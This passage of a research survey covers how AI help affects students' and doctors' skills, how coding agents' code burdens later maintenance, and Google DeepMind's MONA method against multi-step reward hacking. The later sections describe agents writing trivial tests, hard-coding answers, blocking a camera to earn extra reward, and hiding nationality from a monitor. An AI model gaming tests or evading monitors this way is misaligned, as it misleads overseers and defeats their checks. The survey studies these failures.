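In *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026) tracked homework and exam results for 26,811 Chinese students in grades 7–12 over 30 months. Students started using AI at different times, so the researchers compared how each student's results changed after starting with the changes among students who had not started. Homework scores rose by 18%, and according to The Decoder, the time spent on homework fell from 64 to 45 minutes. Scores on monthly closed-book exams dropped by 20% within six months. The losses on high school and college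 entrance exams were 18% and 24%, but took about two years to appear in full, so an evaluator who stopped after the first year would have underestimated the damage.

Strömberg and colleagues found the losses concentrated among the roughly 80% of AI users who had very short homework times and high scores, which suggests that the AI was doing their homework. Users who spent as long on homework as non-users lost little. An analysis of millions of interactions on the mathematics platform ALEKS is consistent with this. FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI* reports that many students seem to be finishing assignments faster and learning less from them.

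However, the Chinese students decided for themselves when to start using AI. A student who is losing interest in school may turn to AI to get through homework, and their exam scores might have fallen anyway. AI use jumped when DeepSeek released new models in September 2024 and January 2025, so personal circumstances cannot explain all of the timing, but they may still explain who started and who kept working. The study is much better evidence of how long the effects take to appear than of their exact size.

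### Endoscopists before and after AI

AI help may keep students from gaining a skill, and it may also weaken skills that experts already have. During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) asked whether doctors who get used to this help find fewer adenomas when it is off, in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*.

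The study covered 19 endoscopists at four centers in Poland and included only colonoscopies done without AI. In the three months before the centers introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to The Hospitalist, so inexperience was not the cause.

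Other changes could have caused the decline. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* lists trends over time, seasonal variation and a different mix of patients. For example, once AI was available, doctors might have used it for patients who seemed likely to have adenomas, leaving fewer adenomas to find among the rest. The researchers adjusted for factors such as age and sex and still found a decline, but they could not adjust for everything that influenced who got AI.

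Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
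| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Afterwards, neither group's rate differed significantly from its starting rate.

Pedersen and colleagues think they may have found no deskilling because of when they measured skill. The Polish doctors did some procedures without AI while still using it for others, whereas the Norwegian doctors no longer had it at all. If skill recovers once the AI is gone, both studies could be right. But the experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill. The less experienced ones gained about 17 months of experience between the first and last phases, which could have hidden some loss. Three of these seven doctors also did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase.

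Evidence of lasting gains is thinner. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI did better in later independent work, but they looked back at the records of only six people. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study in which detection without AI did not decline and the doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster, though doctors could have improved for other reasons over that time.

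### A year with cancer specialists

Denton and colleagues cite *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026), a year-long study by Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, as evidence of a gradual loss of expertise. The study followed a North American hospital group as it introduced an AI system that plans radiation treatment. The 42 participants included doctors, physicists, administrators and dosimetrists, who design the treatment plans. The researchers held 24 interviews and five workshops and observed 52 work sessions.

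Planning became 15% faster, and plans improved slightly. But one dosimetrist who used to draw up three or four alternative plans by hand now often stopped at one or two, and a senior doctor said, "My intuition is rusting." By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower at planning by hand.

These accounts are detailed and come from people who know the work well, but they are weak evidence of how much skill anyone lost. The researchers did not test participants before the system arrived and had no comparison group. In the only direct check, an informal exercise, a couple of dosimetrists made a plan without AI and took longer than they used to. People who have got used to a fast tool may also feel slow without it even if their skill is unchanged. Ehsan and colleagues do show convincingly that specialists worried about deskilling and checked alternatives less often,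 neither of which showed up in the hospital's figures on speed and plan quality.

### Whether people should take the test without AI

One administrator at the hospital asked, "If everything looks good, what exactly is the problem?" If the AI will always be there, a test without it may measure a skill nobody needs. People use AI when they can. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of participants assigned to work without AI used it anyway.

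For schoolwork, this objection leaves out the purpose of practice, which is to learn. Nobody needs the answers to the exercises, so a higher practice score has no value if the student learns nothing. The right comparison is also with a student who learns without AI and uses it later, because that student can have the same tool in any future job and keeps the extra skill. The GPT Base students scored 5.4 points lower on the exam, and all they gained was some saved effort.

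At work, the output matters for its own sake, so whether AI help is a net benefit depends on how often people work without it. The Polish doctors performed 648 colonoscopies without AI in the three months after it arrived, so working without it was an ordinary part of their job. Suppose reliance on AI lowers detection by 6 points when it is off, and AI raises detection by 6 points, an invented figure, when it is on. The hospital then finds more adenomas than it would without AI if it uses AI in more than half of its procedures. The experienced doctors in Norway had no gain to offset a loss.

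People may also need the skill to catch the AI's mistakes. Suppose the AI is right with probability r and the user notices and corrects a mistake with probability c. The final answer is then right with probability

r + (1 − r)c.

If r is 0.51, as with GPT Base, a fall in c from 0.5 to 0.4 lowers the result from 75.5% to 70.6%. If r is 0.99, the same fall lowers it from 99.5% to 99.4%. Current models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics than GPT-4 did in 2023, so the objection is stronger for that kind of problem. It is weaker where a single mistake can be fatal, and for long outages, when everyone has to work without the system at the same time.

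Shen and Tamkin designed their quiz to test skills used in checking code, such as finding errors, reading code and understanding concepts. They left out writing code because an AI or a web search can easily fix the syntax. But programmers can also ask an AI to help them check. In a more realistic test, researchers would plant mistakes in the AI's output and count how many of them people catch while still using the AI. A separate test without AI would measure how well people manage during an outage.

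Some of the cancer specialists had found their own ways to stay in practice. One made at least one plan a week without the AI, and a physicist had colleagues guess the AI's output before running it. Ehsan and colleagues did not measure whether these habits preserved the specialists' skill. If an hour or two of practice a week is enough, the hospital could keep most of the time the AI saved.

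## Coding agents scored when tests pass and again when the code is changed

A coding agent reads a program, edits its files and runs commands to check the result. Its score is usually final once the tests have run. But programs stay in use for years and keep changing, so whoever works on the code next has to build on what the agent left. Researchers have measured how this affects later work over spans ranging from one further task to several months.

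### How SWE-bench scores a patch

The best-known test of coding agents, SWE-bench, takes its tasks from GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code. Each task begins with an issue, meaning a bug report or a request for a change, that a project's own developers have already dealt with. As the research group Epoch AI explains, the agent receives the description of the issue and the code from before the fix. It submits a patch, which is a set of edits, and the grading software then runs two sets of tests on the edited code:

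- **Fail-to-Pass** tests fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix.
- **Pass-to-Pass** tests already pass on the old code and should still pass afterwards.

The patch counts as a success if every test in both sets passes, and the episode ends there. The Pass-to-Pass tests check that existing features still work, but no test checks how easy the next change will be.

Even within this short window, the score can be wrong. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, cites an audit that found about one in five "solved" patches from the top 30 agents were incorrect but passed weak tests. OpenAI points out that developers write tests to check one specific change, so the tests may also reject other valid solutions.

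Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked tasks, are now close to the maximum. Claude Fable 5 reached 95.0%, according to *Vibe Coding*. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) found that the top entries on the public leaderboard solve the same 285 tasks and fail the same 51, so the score barely distinguishes them.

### What maintainers would accept

METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, from three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 patches by five AI models. Of these patches, 265 had passed the automatic tests. The maintainers decided whether they would add each patch to the project, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it.

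Maintainers accepted only 68% of 47 human-written patches that the projects had actually merged. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% acceptance gets a score of 34 / 68 = 50%. After this adjustment, acceptance was on average 24.2 percentage points below the automatic score, compared with 34.9 points before it.

METR changed what evaluators measured more than when they measured it, because the maintainers judged the code without waiting to see what happened to it. Some of the rejected patches did not fix the issue or broke other code, which better tests could have caught immediately. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. When maintainers reject working code for its style, they are partly predicting later problems, because untidy code slows people down only when they have to read or change it.

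The agents also got only one attempt and no feedback, a disadvantage human developers usually don't have. METR does not claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable patches, and thinks better prompting could solve many of the problems. The newest model in the review was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

### Rebuilding a function and then changing it

To find out whether AI-written code really is harder to change, researchers can give an agent a second task on top of it. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, introduced a method called CodeThread that turns one SWE-bench task into two:

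1. The researchers delete the contents of the relevant functions (named blocks of code that each do a particular job) and keep only their names and inputs.
2. An agent rewrites the functions from a description.
3. The researchers keep the result only if it passes all the Pass-to-Pass tests and still fails all the Fail-to-Pass tests. The old features then work again, but the agent has not already solved the original issue.
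4. The agent tries to solve the original issue twice, starting once from its own version and once from the human developers' version.

The table shows how many percentage points the success rate changed when agents built on AI-written code instead of human code. It includes only tasks on which all four models passed the filter.

| Tasks | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
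| SWE-bench Verified | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| SWE-bench Pro | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |

Some of these figures come from very few tasks. The FeatBench row covers 16 tasks, so one task changes the score by about 6 points, and every difference in the Multilingual row is a single task. The 13.1-point drop on SWE-bench Pro comes from a much larger sample. Across the full results for all models, agents solved 1,362 issues when they started from human code and 1,231 when they started from their own, a drop of about 5 points.

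Patel and colleagues looked for the cause in the 454 cases where an agent succeeded from only one of the two starting points. Changes in how the code handled bad input or errors predicted which version would do better, but standard measures of complexity and length in the rewritten functions did not. For example, the human version might stop with an error when a piece of data is missing, while the agent's version silently continues with an empty value. Where an agent had introduced a difference like this, the odds that only the human version led to success were 1.83 times as high.

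This explains only part of the drop. The researchers had an AI model examine 262 cases in which the agent's version behaved differently from the human version and only the human's led to success. The model traced the failed test to that difference in about a fifth of the cases. The cause of most of the others is unknown.

### One task from two starting points

*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used real sequences of changes instead of deleted functions. Its benchmark, SWE-Maintain, contains 100 sequences of three tasks each from the histories of 50 Python projects. An agent does the second and third tasks twice, once starting from the developers' earlier changes and once from its own. Everything else stays the same, so a consistent difference in results must come from the starting code.

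One of their published examples involves a library that reads patches. The agent was Claude Code running the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

In the first task, the agent had to add a function that reads a patch from a piece of text. The human developers had wrapped the text so that the library could read it like an open file. The agent instead split the text into lines, which removed the line-ending characters. Its version failed the hidden tests, but the agent never saw the result.

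In the second task, the agent had to let another part of the library accept text as well. When it started from the developers' code, it wrapped the text as they had and passed the tests, but when it started from its own code, it reused the line-splitting method and failed them.

| Starting code | New task solved | New task solved and all earlier tests pass |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' | 1 | 1 |
| Agent's own | 0 | 0 |
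| Difference | −1 | −1 |

A pair of runs gets −1 if the agent succeeds only from the developers' code, +1 if it succeeds only from its own, and 0 if the results are the same. The researchers averaged 1,996 such pairs, from five coding systems with two language models. For the new task alone, the average was −0.056, or a drop of 5.6 percentage points. When all earlier tests also had to pass, agents succeeded only from the developers' code in 346 pairs and only from their own code in 66. The drop was therefore

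(66 − 346) / 1,996 = −14.0 percentage points.

Both runs start the first task of each sequence from identical code, so any difference in their results on that task should reflect chance. That difference was 1.8 points in the opposite direction, so random variation is unlikely to explain the later drop.

Pan and colleagues then split the pairs by whether the agent's starting code passed all the earlier tests. The success rates in this table use the stricter measure.

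| Agent's starting code | Pairs | Success from developers' code | Success from agent's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails an earlier test | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |

The first row overstates the harm, since an old failure counts against the agent until the agent fixes it without being asked. But even on the new task alone, these agents did 7.6 points worse when starting from their own code. The second row shows no such disadvantage. After the researchers removed tasks that the earlier code had already solved or that they could not check, agents did 2.7 points better when starting from their own code (95% confidence interval −0.5 to +6.1).

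Some of the old failures may not have been real mistakes. In 26% of cases, the tests failed because of missing names or mismatched inputs, which can happen when an agent makes a reasonable choice that differs from the developers'. The researchers therefore also looked separately at cases in which the code ran but gave wrong results. In those cases, the drop on the new task was smaller, at 4.4 points, but still significant.

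### Why the two studies disagree

Both studies tried to test code that had passed its earlier tests, but only CodeThread found that agents did worse with it. They differed in several ways:

| | CodeThread | SWE-Maintain |
|---|---|---|
| First task | Rewrite whole functions | Make a real change, typically about 17 lines in the developers' version |
| Next task | Solve an issue involving those functions | Make a later change, which is unrelated in 55 of 200 cases |
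| Models | Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5, GLM 4.7, MiniMax M2.5 | GPT-5.6-Luna, DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
| Filter | Old features work, new issue unsolved | Hidden tests of all earlier tasks pass |
| Change with agent code | About −5 points | +2.7 points |

Chance is unlikely to explain these results. In CodeThread, the human version did better in 292 of the 454 cases where the results differed, far more than the half that chance would predict. SWE-Maintain's interval excludes a drop of 5 points or more.

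The filters may explain more, because they test different things. A CodeThread agent rewrites a whole function, and the project's existing tests may cover only some of what the original function did. The agent's version can pass them all and still handle bad input differently. In SWE-Maintain, the hidden tests focus on the requested change, and the code around it is usually still the developers' own. Some of the code that passed CodeThread's filter may therefore have contained mistakes or differences that the tests missed. Both studies would then show that agents struggle with code that doesn't behave as the next task assumes, whether or not a test has caught the difference.

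The complexity of the earlier code did not predict later failures in either study, which also fits this explanation. But the unexplained cases in CodeThread may have other causes. The amount of overlap between tasks does not explain the failures by itself, since agents in SWE-Maintain did better when their earlier change had touched functions that the next task needed.

The choice of models could also affect the results. A newer study, *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026), compared how well 11 current models built on human code and on their own code when both had passed hidden tests. On average, the models did 1 point worse on their own code. Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 did 3 to 4 points worse, while the other eight showed no clear difference. So some models seem to do slightly worse when they build on verified agent code, but the drop is much smaller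 than the largest ones in CodeThread. Rerunning CodeThread with current models would show whether the models or the tasks made the difference.

### Extending a program again and again

In all of these experiments, the agents started from programs that people had designed. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) had agents start from scratch and build on their own design decisions. Its 36 problems have three to eight stages each, 196 in total. In one problem, the agent first writes a tool that searches Python files, then must add support for other programming languages, more complex search patterns and automatic corrections. An agent that writes the first version for Python alone will have to redo much of it.

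None of the 15 models solved a whole problem. The best, GPT 5.5, passed all the tests at 14.8% of stages. This score includes the tests from earlier stages, so one early mistake can count against the agent many times. Without those earlier tests, GPT 5.5 passed 28.1% of stages.

The researchers also measured the code itself. One measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that are duplicated or needlessly wordy. The other, erosion, shows how much of a program's complexity sits in a few complicated functions. It starts from cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a function and goes up with each added branch. Every function gets a weight of

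complexity × √(number of lines),

and erosion is the share of the total weight in functions whose complexity is above 10. Suppose a program has one function with a complexity of 20 and 100 lines, which gives it a weight of 20 × 10 = 200. It also has five functions with a complexity of 5 and 16 lines, with a weight of 5 × 4 = 20 each. Its erosion is 200 / 300 = 0.67.

The agents' programs averaged 0.68, compared with 0.34 for 473 human-run projects on GitHub. Erosion increased over time in 77% of the agents' runs and 53% of the human projects. This comparison is approximate because the agents were building small programs from scratch, while many of the human projects were mature.

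It is also uncertain how much harm erosion does. The results of CodeThread and SWE-Maintain suggest that complicated code doesn't hinder the next agent much. It may hinder people more, since they have to understand the code before changing it, but Patel and colleagues left out human programmers because recruiting enough of them would have been impractical. These experiments may therefore understate the harm to projects that plan to have people maintain their code.

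### Months after projects adopted Cursor

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026) studied 806 GitHub projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, between January 2024 and March 2025. The study identified these projects by their Cursor configuration files and matched them with 1,380 similar projects that had no such files.

A simple comparison of each project before and after adoption would also pick up everything else that changed in those months. The researchers used a difference-in-differences design, which subtracts the change that similar projects went through over the same period. Suppose that projects with Cursor go from adding 1,000 lines of code a month to adding 1,500, while the others go from 1,000 to 1,200. The first group grew by a factor of 1.5 and the second by 1.2, so the estimated effect of Cursor is 1.5 / 1.2 = 1.25, an increase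 of 25%. With logarithms, this division becomes a subtraction:

ln 1.5 − ln 1.2 = 0.223, and e^0.223 = 1.25.

The study's estimate for code complexity on this scale was 0.348, which means complexity was 41.6% higher than it would have been without Cursor (e^0.348 = 1.416).

The method assumes that the two groups would have changed in parallel if no project had adopted Cursor. Nobody can test this directly, but the researchers found no significant difference in the groups' trends before adoption. Because projects adopted Cursor at different times, they used data from months without Cursor to predict how each project would have changed without it, and compared the prediction with what happened.

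| Measure | Average change after adoption |
|---|---|
| Lines added per month | +28.6% |
| Separate changes (commits) per month | +2.6%, not significant |
| Warnings from automatic code checks | +30.3% |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7.0%, not significant |
| Code complexity | +41.6% |

The effect on speed changed over time, which the averages don't show. Lines added rose by a factor of three to five in the first month, but the gain in speed had disappeared after two months. The increases in warnings and complexity lasted. A team that evaluated Cursor after four weeks would have seen a large improvement, but by six months little of that gain would have remained and the code would have been more complicated.

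The projects' loss of speed partly reflects whether people kept using Cursor, not just the quality of the code it wrote. He and colleagues found that more complex code led to slower work later, but they calculate that complexity would have had to increase about threefold to cancel the gain from Cursor. They think many developers got frustrated with the tool and stopped using it. In months when people were still editing Cursor's configuration files, work on the projects continued to go faster. Much of the increase in warnings also came from having more code to check.

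The study also has no record of how much each team used Cursor, and some of the comparison projects probably used other AI tools. Its data end in August 2025, so it covers agents that developers have since replaced.

### Mistakes and costs left to others

Most of the failures in these studies seem to come from limited capability. The agent that removed the line endings could not see the hidden tests and had no reason to suspect a mistake. Cuadron and Gupta also asked ten models to review finished code, half of which was wrong. The models judged it correctly 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. An agent that cannot recognize wrong code can report unfinished work as complete without intending to deceive. The user is misinformed either way, but developers would need to fix this problem by making the agent better at checking its work.

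Alignment becomes relevant when an agent could have avoided later trouble but didn't. The prompt experiments in SlopCodeBench are the best evidence of this. When told only to solve the problem, GPT 5.5 wrote code with an average erosion of 0.49. When Orlanski and colleagues listed the kinds of bloated code it should avoid, erosion fell to 0.21, so the model could write much simpler code but did not do so by default. However, the share of stages it passed also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%, and a user who needs a working program today might reasonably prefer the more complicated version. The instruction also hardly changed how quickly the code got worse from one stage to the next, so some of the problem seems to be a limit of capability.

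Pan and colleagues describe a case that looks more like an agent passing the test and leaving the remaining work to others. The agent had to make a scheduling library work with Python 3, which no longer has some names that the old code used. The developers had defined these names once for the whole file, but the agent changed only the places that the task exercised. Its change passed the tests for that task and the next one, but later code from the project's history used the same names elsewhere, and 8 of 10 tests failed.

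This outcome might have been less serious in practice than the evaluation suggests. The later code came from developers who were relying on their own fix, and programmers working with the agent's version would probably have noticed the missing names as soon as they ran their code. We also can't tell from the example whether the agent overlooked the rest of the file or chose the smallest change that would pass.

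To distinguish these explanations, researchers could repeat such tasks and tell the agent that someone else will have to extend the code. If the agent then fixes the whole file, it already had the ability to do so. Researchers would also need to compare agents that differ only in their training to find out whether rewarding passed tests makes agents neglect later work. None of these studies did that, and none was designed to detect reward hacking over several steps.

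### Current models and an outside check

The study by Cuadron and Gupta also shows how much newer models have improved. They built 280 chains of 20 requests from the histories of 140 Python projects. The agent handles each request in a new conversation, starting with the code it left after the previous request. Hidden tests run after every request, but the agent never receives the results. The table shows three versions of the same model line.

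| Model | Requests completed | Final code passes every test | No failure at any step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | 66.2% | 39.2% | 27.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 80.8% | 61.6% | 50.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | 84.0% | 66.7% | 55.8% |

This is fast progress for four months. GPT-6 Astra's final code passed every test in 53.2% of chains, and the average for all ten models was 51%.

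Cuadron and Gupta contrast this 51% with the 95% of requests that agents complete when they take them one at a time. Most of that difference is simple multiplication. Even if one failure had no effect on the next request, an agent with a 95% success rate would complete 20 requests in a row only

0.95²⁰ = 36%

of the time. The models actually got through a chain without any failure 39% of the time on average.

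Giving agents the same request on different starting code provides better evidence that mistakes do lasting damage. When the starting code contained an undetected mistake from an earlier request, agents failed 9 to 19 percentage points more often than when they started from the developers' code. Newer models made fewer mistakes, but each mistake harmed their later work about as much as it did for older models. They have therefore narrowed the gap mainly by getting more requests right the first time.

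Recent evidence about what maintainers would accept is scarcer. Hyrax (2026), a vendor's blog, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 13.4% on the hardest part of FrontierCode, a benchmark with acceptance criteria written by maintainers. METR's tasks were much easier, so the two results do not show whether the gap METR found has changed.

Agents can recover some of the losses if they are told that they failed. After each failed request, Cuadron and Gupta told an agent only that verification had failed and gave it one chance to repair the code. The average share of completed chains rose from 51% to 59%. After a successful repair, the next request was no more likely to fail than if the mistake had never happened. But the repairs sometimes broke other things, and the share of chains in which a test that had passed later failed rose by 3 to 9 percentage points.

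More specific feedback works better. For two models, telling the agent once which tests had failed helped about as much as telling it in three rounds that something was wrong. Pan and colleagues recommend that projects keep the tests from earlier tasks and run them after every change an agent makes. These tests cover only behavior that someone thought to check, so they would not have caught the missing names in the scheduling library before the later code arrived. For features without tests, Cuadron and Gupta advise users to try each one before asking for another that depends on it. Rare false alarms do little damage. When the researchers wrongly rejected one in ten correct submissions, the share of completed projects fell by at most 2 percentage points.

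## Training agents on rewards that arrive several steps later

Coding agents recover some of their losses when they learn that an earlier request failed. Developers can go further and train an agent on later results, crediting each action for everything that follows from it. This lengthens the optimization horizon and can teach the agent to plan ahead. But it can also make the agent's behavior worse, because it gives the agent a reason to influence how people measure those results.

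In *MONA* (2025), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind call the resulting problem multi-step reward hacking. In single-step reward hacking, one unwanted action earns a high reward by itself, as when a flattering reply gets a thumbs-up. Multi-step hacking takes at least two actions that would not earn the reward separately, such as writing an easy test and then passing it. They propose a training method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), which is meant to remove the incentive for such plans even when nobody can recognize them.

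### Two ways of giving credit

In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favors the action with the highest expected total of present and future rewards. If the agent takes action aᵢ in state sᵢ, and the episode ends at step T, this total is

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + γ r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ² r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + … + γᵀ⁻ⁱ r(s_T, a_T),

where r is the reward for one step and γ is the discount factor. MONA keeps the first reward and replaces all the others with a forecast:

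r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + A(sᵢ, aᵢ).

The approval A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person or another model, but must judge the action before seeing its results. If the overseer waited for the results, the later rewards would re-enter the formula through A.

The optimization horizon is now a single step, but the agent can still learn to act with the future in mind because the overseer considers later consequences. RLHF on single replies works similarly, since the rater judges a reply before its consequences arrive. Judging this early was a weakness for shopping advice and companionship, but it offers some protection when an agent can influence its own later rewards.

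Farquhar and colleagues prove that, at each step, ordinary reinforcement learning gives the agent an incentive to control every later state and reward in the episode, whereas MONA gives it an incentive to control only the immediate state, the immediate reward and the overseer's approval. An agent trained with MONA therefore still has a reason to make its current action look good to the overseer.

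### A two-step example

One of the paper's test environments, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid in which the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when a box goes in. If the agent blocks the camera first, it can push in two boxes and collect a reward of 1 for each.

Suppose the agent has only two options for its first action. It can push a box in, which ends the episode, or block the camera and then push in both boxes in the next step. The overseer doesn't realize that blocking the camera allows a second score. They see it as a detour, after which the agent will deliver one box slightly late, so they give it an approval of 0.9. (This figure is invented.) With γ = 1, the totals are:

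| First action | Reward now | Later reward | Ordinary total | Approval | MONA total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push one box in | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Block the camera | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning favors blocking the camera, and MONA favors pushing the box in. The designers actually value the first box at +1 and the second at −1, so the camera-blocking plan scores 2 but is worth 0 to them.

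MONA avoids the hack in this example, even though the overseer never detects it, because the overseer sees no benefit in the first step of the plan. If they gave that step an approval above 1, perhaps after seeing the final score, MONA would favor the hack too. Ordinary reinforcement learning would also choose correctly with a discount factor γ below 0.5, because 2γ would then be less than 1. But discounting this heavily would discourage useful plans, which MONA relies on the overseer's forecast to keep.

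### What the agents learned

In their main experiments, Farquhar and colleagues gave both kinds of agent the same rewards at every step. The only difference was whether later rewards counted toward earlier actions.

In the first environment, Gemini 1.5 Flash solved short Python problems in two steps. First it wrote ten tests, which another model graded for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. Then it wrote code, which was scored by how many of those tests it passed. SWE-bench instead uses tests written by a project's own developers.

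After about 500 steps of ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent had to write a program that sorts a list. It wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and submitted code that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent's code sorted the list. Over ten training runs for each method, ordinary reinforcement learning reached higher training scores, but MONA did better on high-quality tests that the researchers had held back.

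The grader gave no credit for coverage, so MONA did not directly reward varied tests either. The agent probably kept writing them because it already tended to and nothing in the training discouraged it. The result is good evidence that MONA removed a bad incentive, but it does not show that MONA can teach an agent a good habit it lacks. The setup was also somewhat artificial, because Gemini was already good at these problems and the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

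In the second environment, the agent summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality and then accepted or rejected the applicant using only the summary. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality predicted the correct answer every time, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned +1 and a wrong one −1, so the best average score without using nationality was

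0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4.

The MONA agent scored close to 0.4. The agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored almost perfectly, which it could do only by using nationality, although a monitor that checked the summaries hardly ever found nationality mentioned. When the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, this agent did much worse, while the MONA agent was unaffected. Rewarding the summary for the later decision had taught the ordinary reinforcement learning agent to pass on information it was supposed to leave out.

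In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward. The agent still concealed it. The penalty therefore doesn't seem to have caused the concealment, and the researchers suspect the model was reluctant to mention nationality before this training began.

In Camera Dropbox, episodes were longer, at up to 50 steps, and the horizon could range from one step to the whole episode. Longer horizons made agents more likely to block the camera. When the researchers added random errors to the overseer's forecasts, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with large errors they could find a horizon that gave good results without hacking. One agent that started with a policy of always blocking the camera unlearned it under MONA, so the method can remove a hack as well as steer an agent away from discovering one.

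### When the overseer sees the outcome

Farquhar and colleagues also tried basing the approval on results. In the loan task, they gave each summary to a separate copy of the model that was no longer learning, and used the reward from that copy's decision as the approval. The hacking returned, as the agent soon learned to write summaries that led the copy to use nationality.

They therefore rank sources of approval by how much each depends on outcomes. The safest overseer asks whether the action would help them finish the task themselves. A less restrictive overseer, the kind used in the main experiments, asks how useful the action seems if the agent carries on. For harder plans, the overseer could consult a prediction market, but traders might foresee that a hack will score well and bid up its price without revealing that it is a hack. The overseer most dependent on outcomes plays out the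 whole episode and rewards the result, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

MONA and RLHS address different failures, although this advice seems to contradict RLHS, which improved shopping assistants by showing raters a simulated outcome. A shopping assistant's false claim about a television is a single-step hack. Hindsight can expose it, but MONA cannot prevent it if the claim convinces the overseer. Hindsight is riskier when the agent can influence the evidence. In RLHS, the assistant's claims could not change the simulated facts about the product, but an agent that works for days on a company's computers may affect much of what its overseer sees later. Farquhar and colleagues think foresight, combined with other defenses against single-step hacks, will be safer for future superhuman systems.

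### What a short horizon costs

MONA does not train an agent to make plans whose value its overseer cannot foresee, and some of these plans are excellent. In 2016, Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably have disapproved of it. In Go, the final score is exactly what the players care about, so MONA would have brought little safety benefit to make up for losing such moves.

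MONA also has a more ordinary drawback when information arrives late. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has criticized myopic training, gives the example of an agent that sends an email. In standard reinforcement learning, the reward can come after the reply, but MONA's overseer has to judge the email before anyone replies.

How much performance suffers depends on how well the overseer forecasts future reward. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval correctly predicts how much reward an expert would earn after each action, the MONA agent will earn at least as much as the expert. If it perfectly predicts what the best possible agent would earn, the MONA agent will do as well as that agent. Real overseers' forecasts are imperfect. Discussing a companion post he wrote with Farquhar and Lindner, Rohin Shah suggests letting the overseer of a computer-using agent see the immediate effect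 of each action, such as the page that a click opens. If the agent clicks the wrong link, the overseer can then approve of going back, so the agent is slower but still useful.

Developers also have to decide how much the agent may do in one step. If the agent can cause serious harm in a single step, MONA offers no protection. Some agents in the coding task found a single-step hack, writing code that listed the expected answer to each test. The hack ultimately failed to increase their reward only because the researchers also penalized long programs.

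Shortening the horizon doesn't guarantee safer behavior either, because a hack may look like the best choice at every step. The paper also gives an invented decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 points and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91. The link between longer horizons and more hacking is therefore a tendency that the experiments support but the researchers could not prove in general. They did not recommend MONA for 2025 systems, where they thought it was enough to monitor agents and correct hacks as they appeared.

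### Follow-ups in 2025 and 2026

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes several ways to limit how strongly a system optimizes. It says that nobody has tried these methods on frontier systems, with the notable exception of myopic training with approval. But the trial it refers to, in the MONA paper, used language models in two-step episodes. Google DeepMind also acknowledges that the method reduces performance and that a very powerful agent could still exploit the approval.

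*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examined forecasts from a learned model instead of a perfect overseer. The first two rows of the table use the MONA team's released data, and the third shows Heath's best result.

| Training | Hacked | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, perfect forecasts | 0% | 99.9% |
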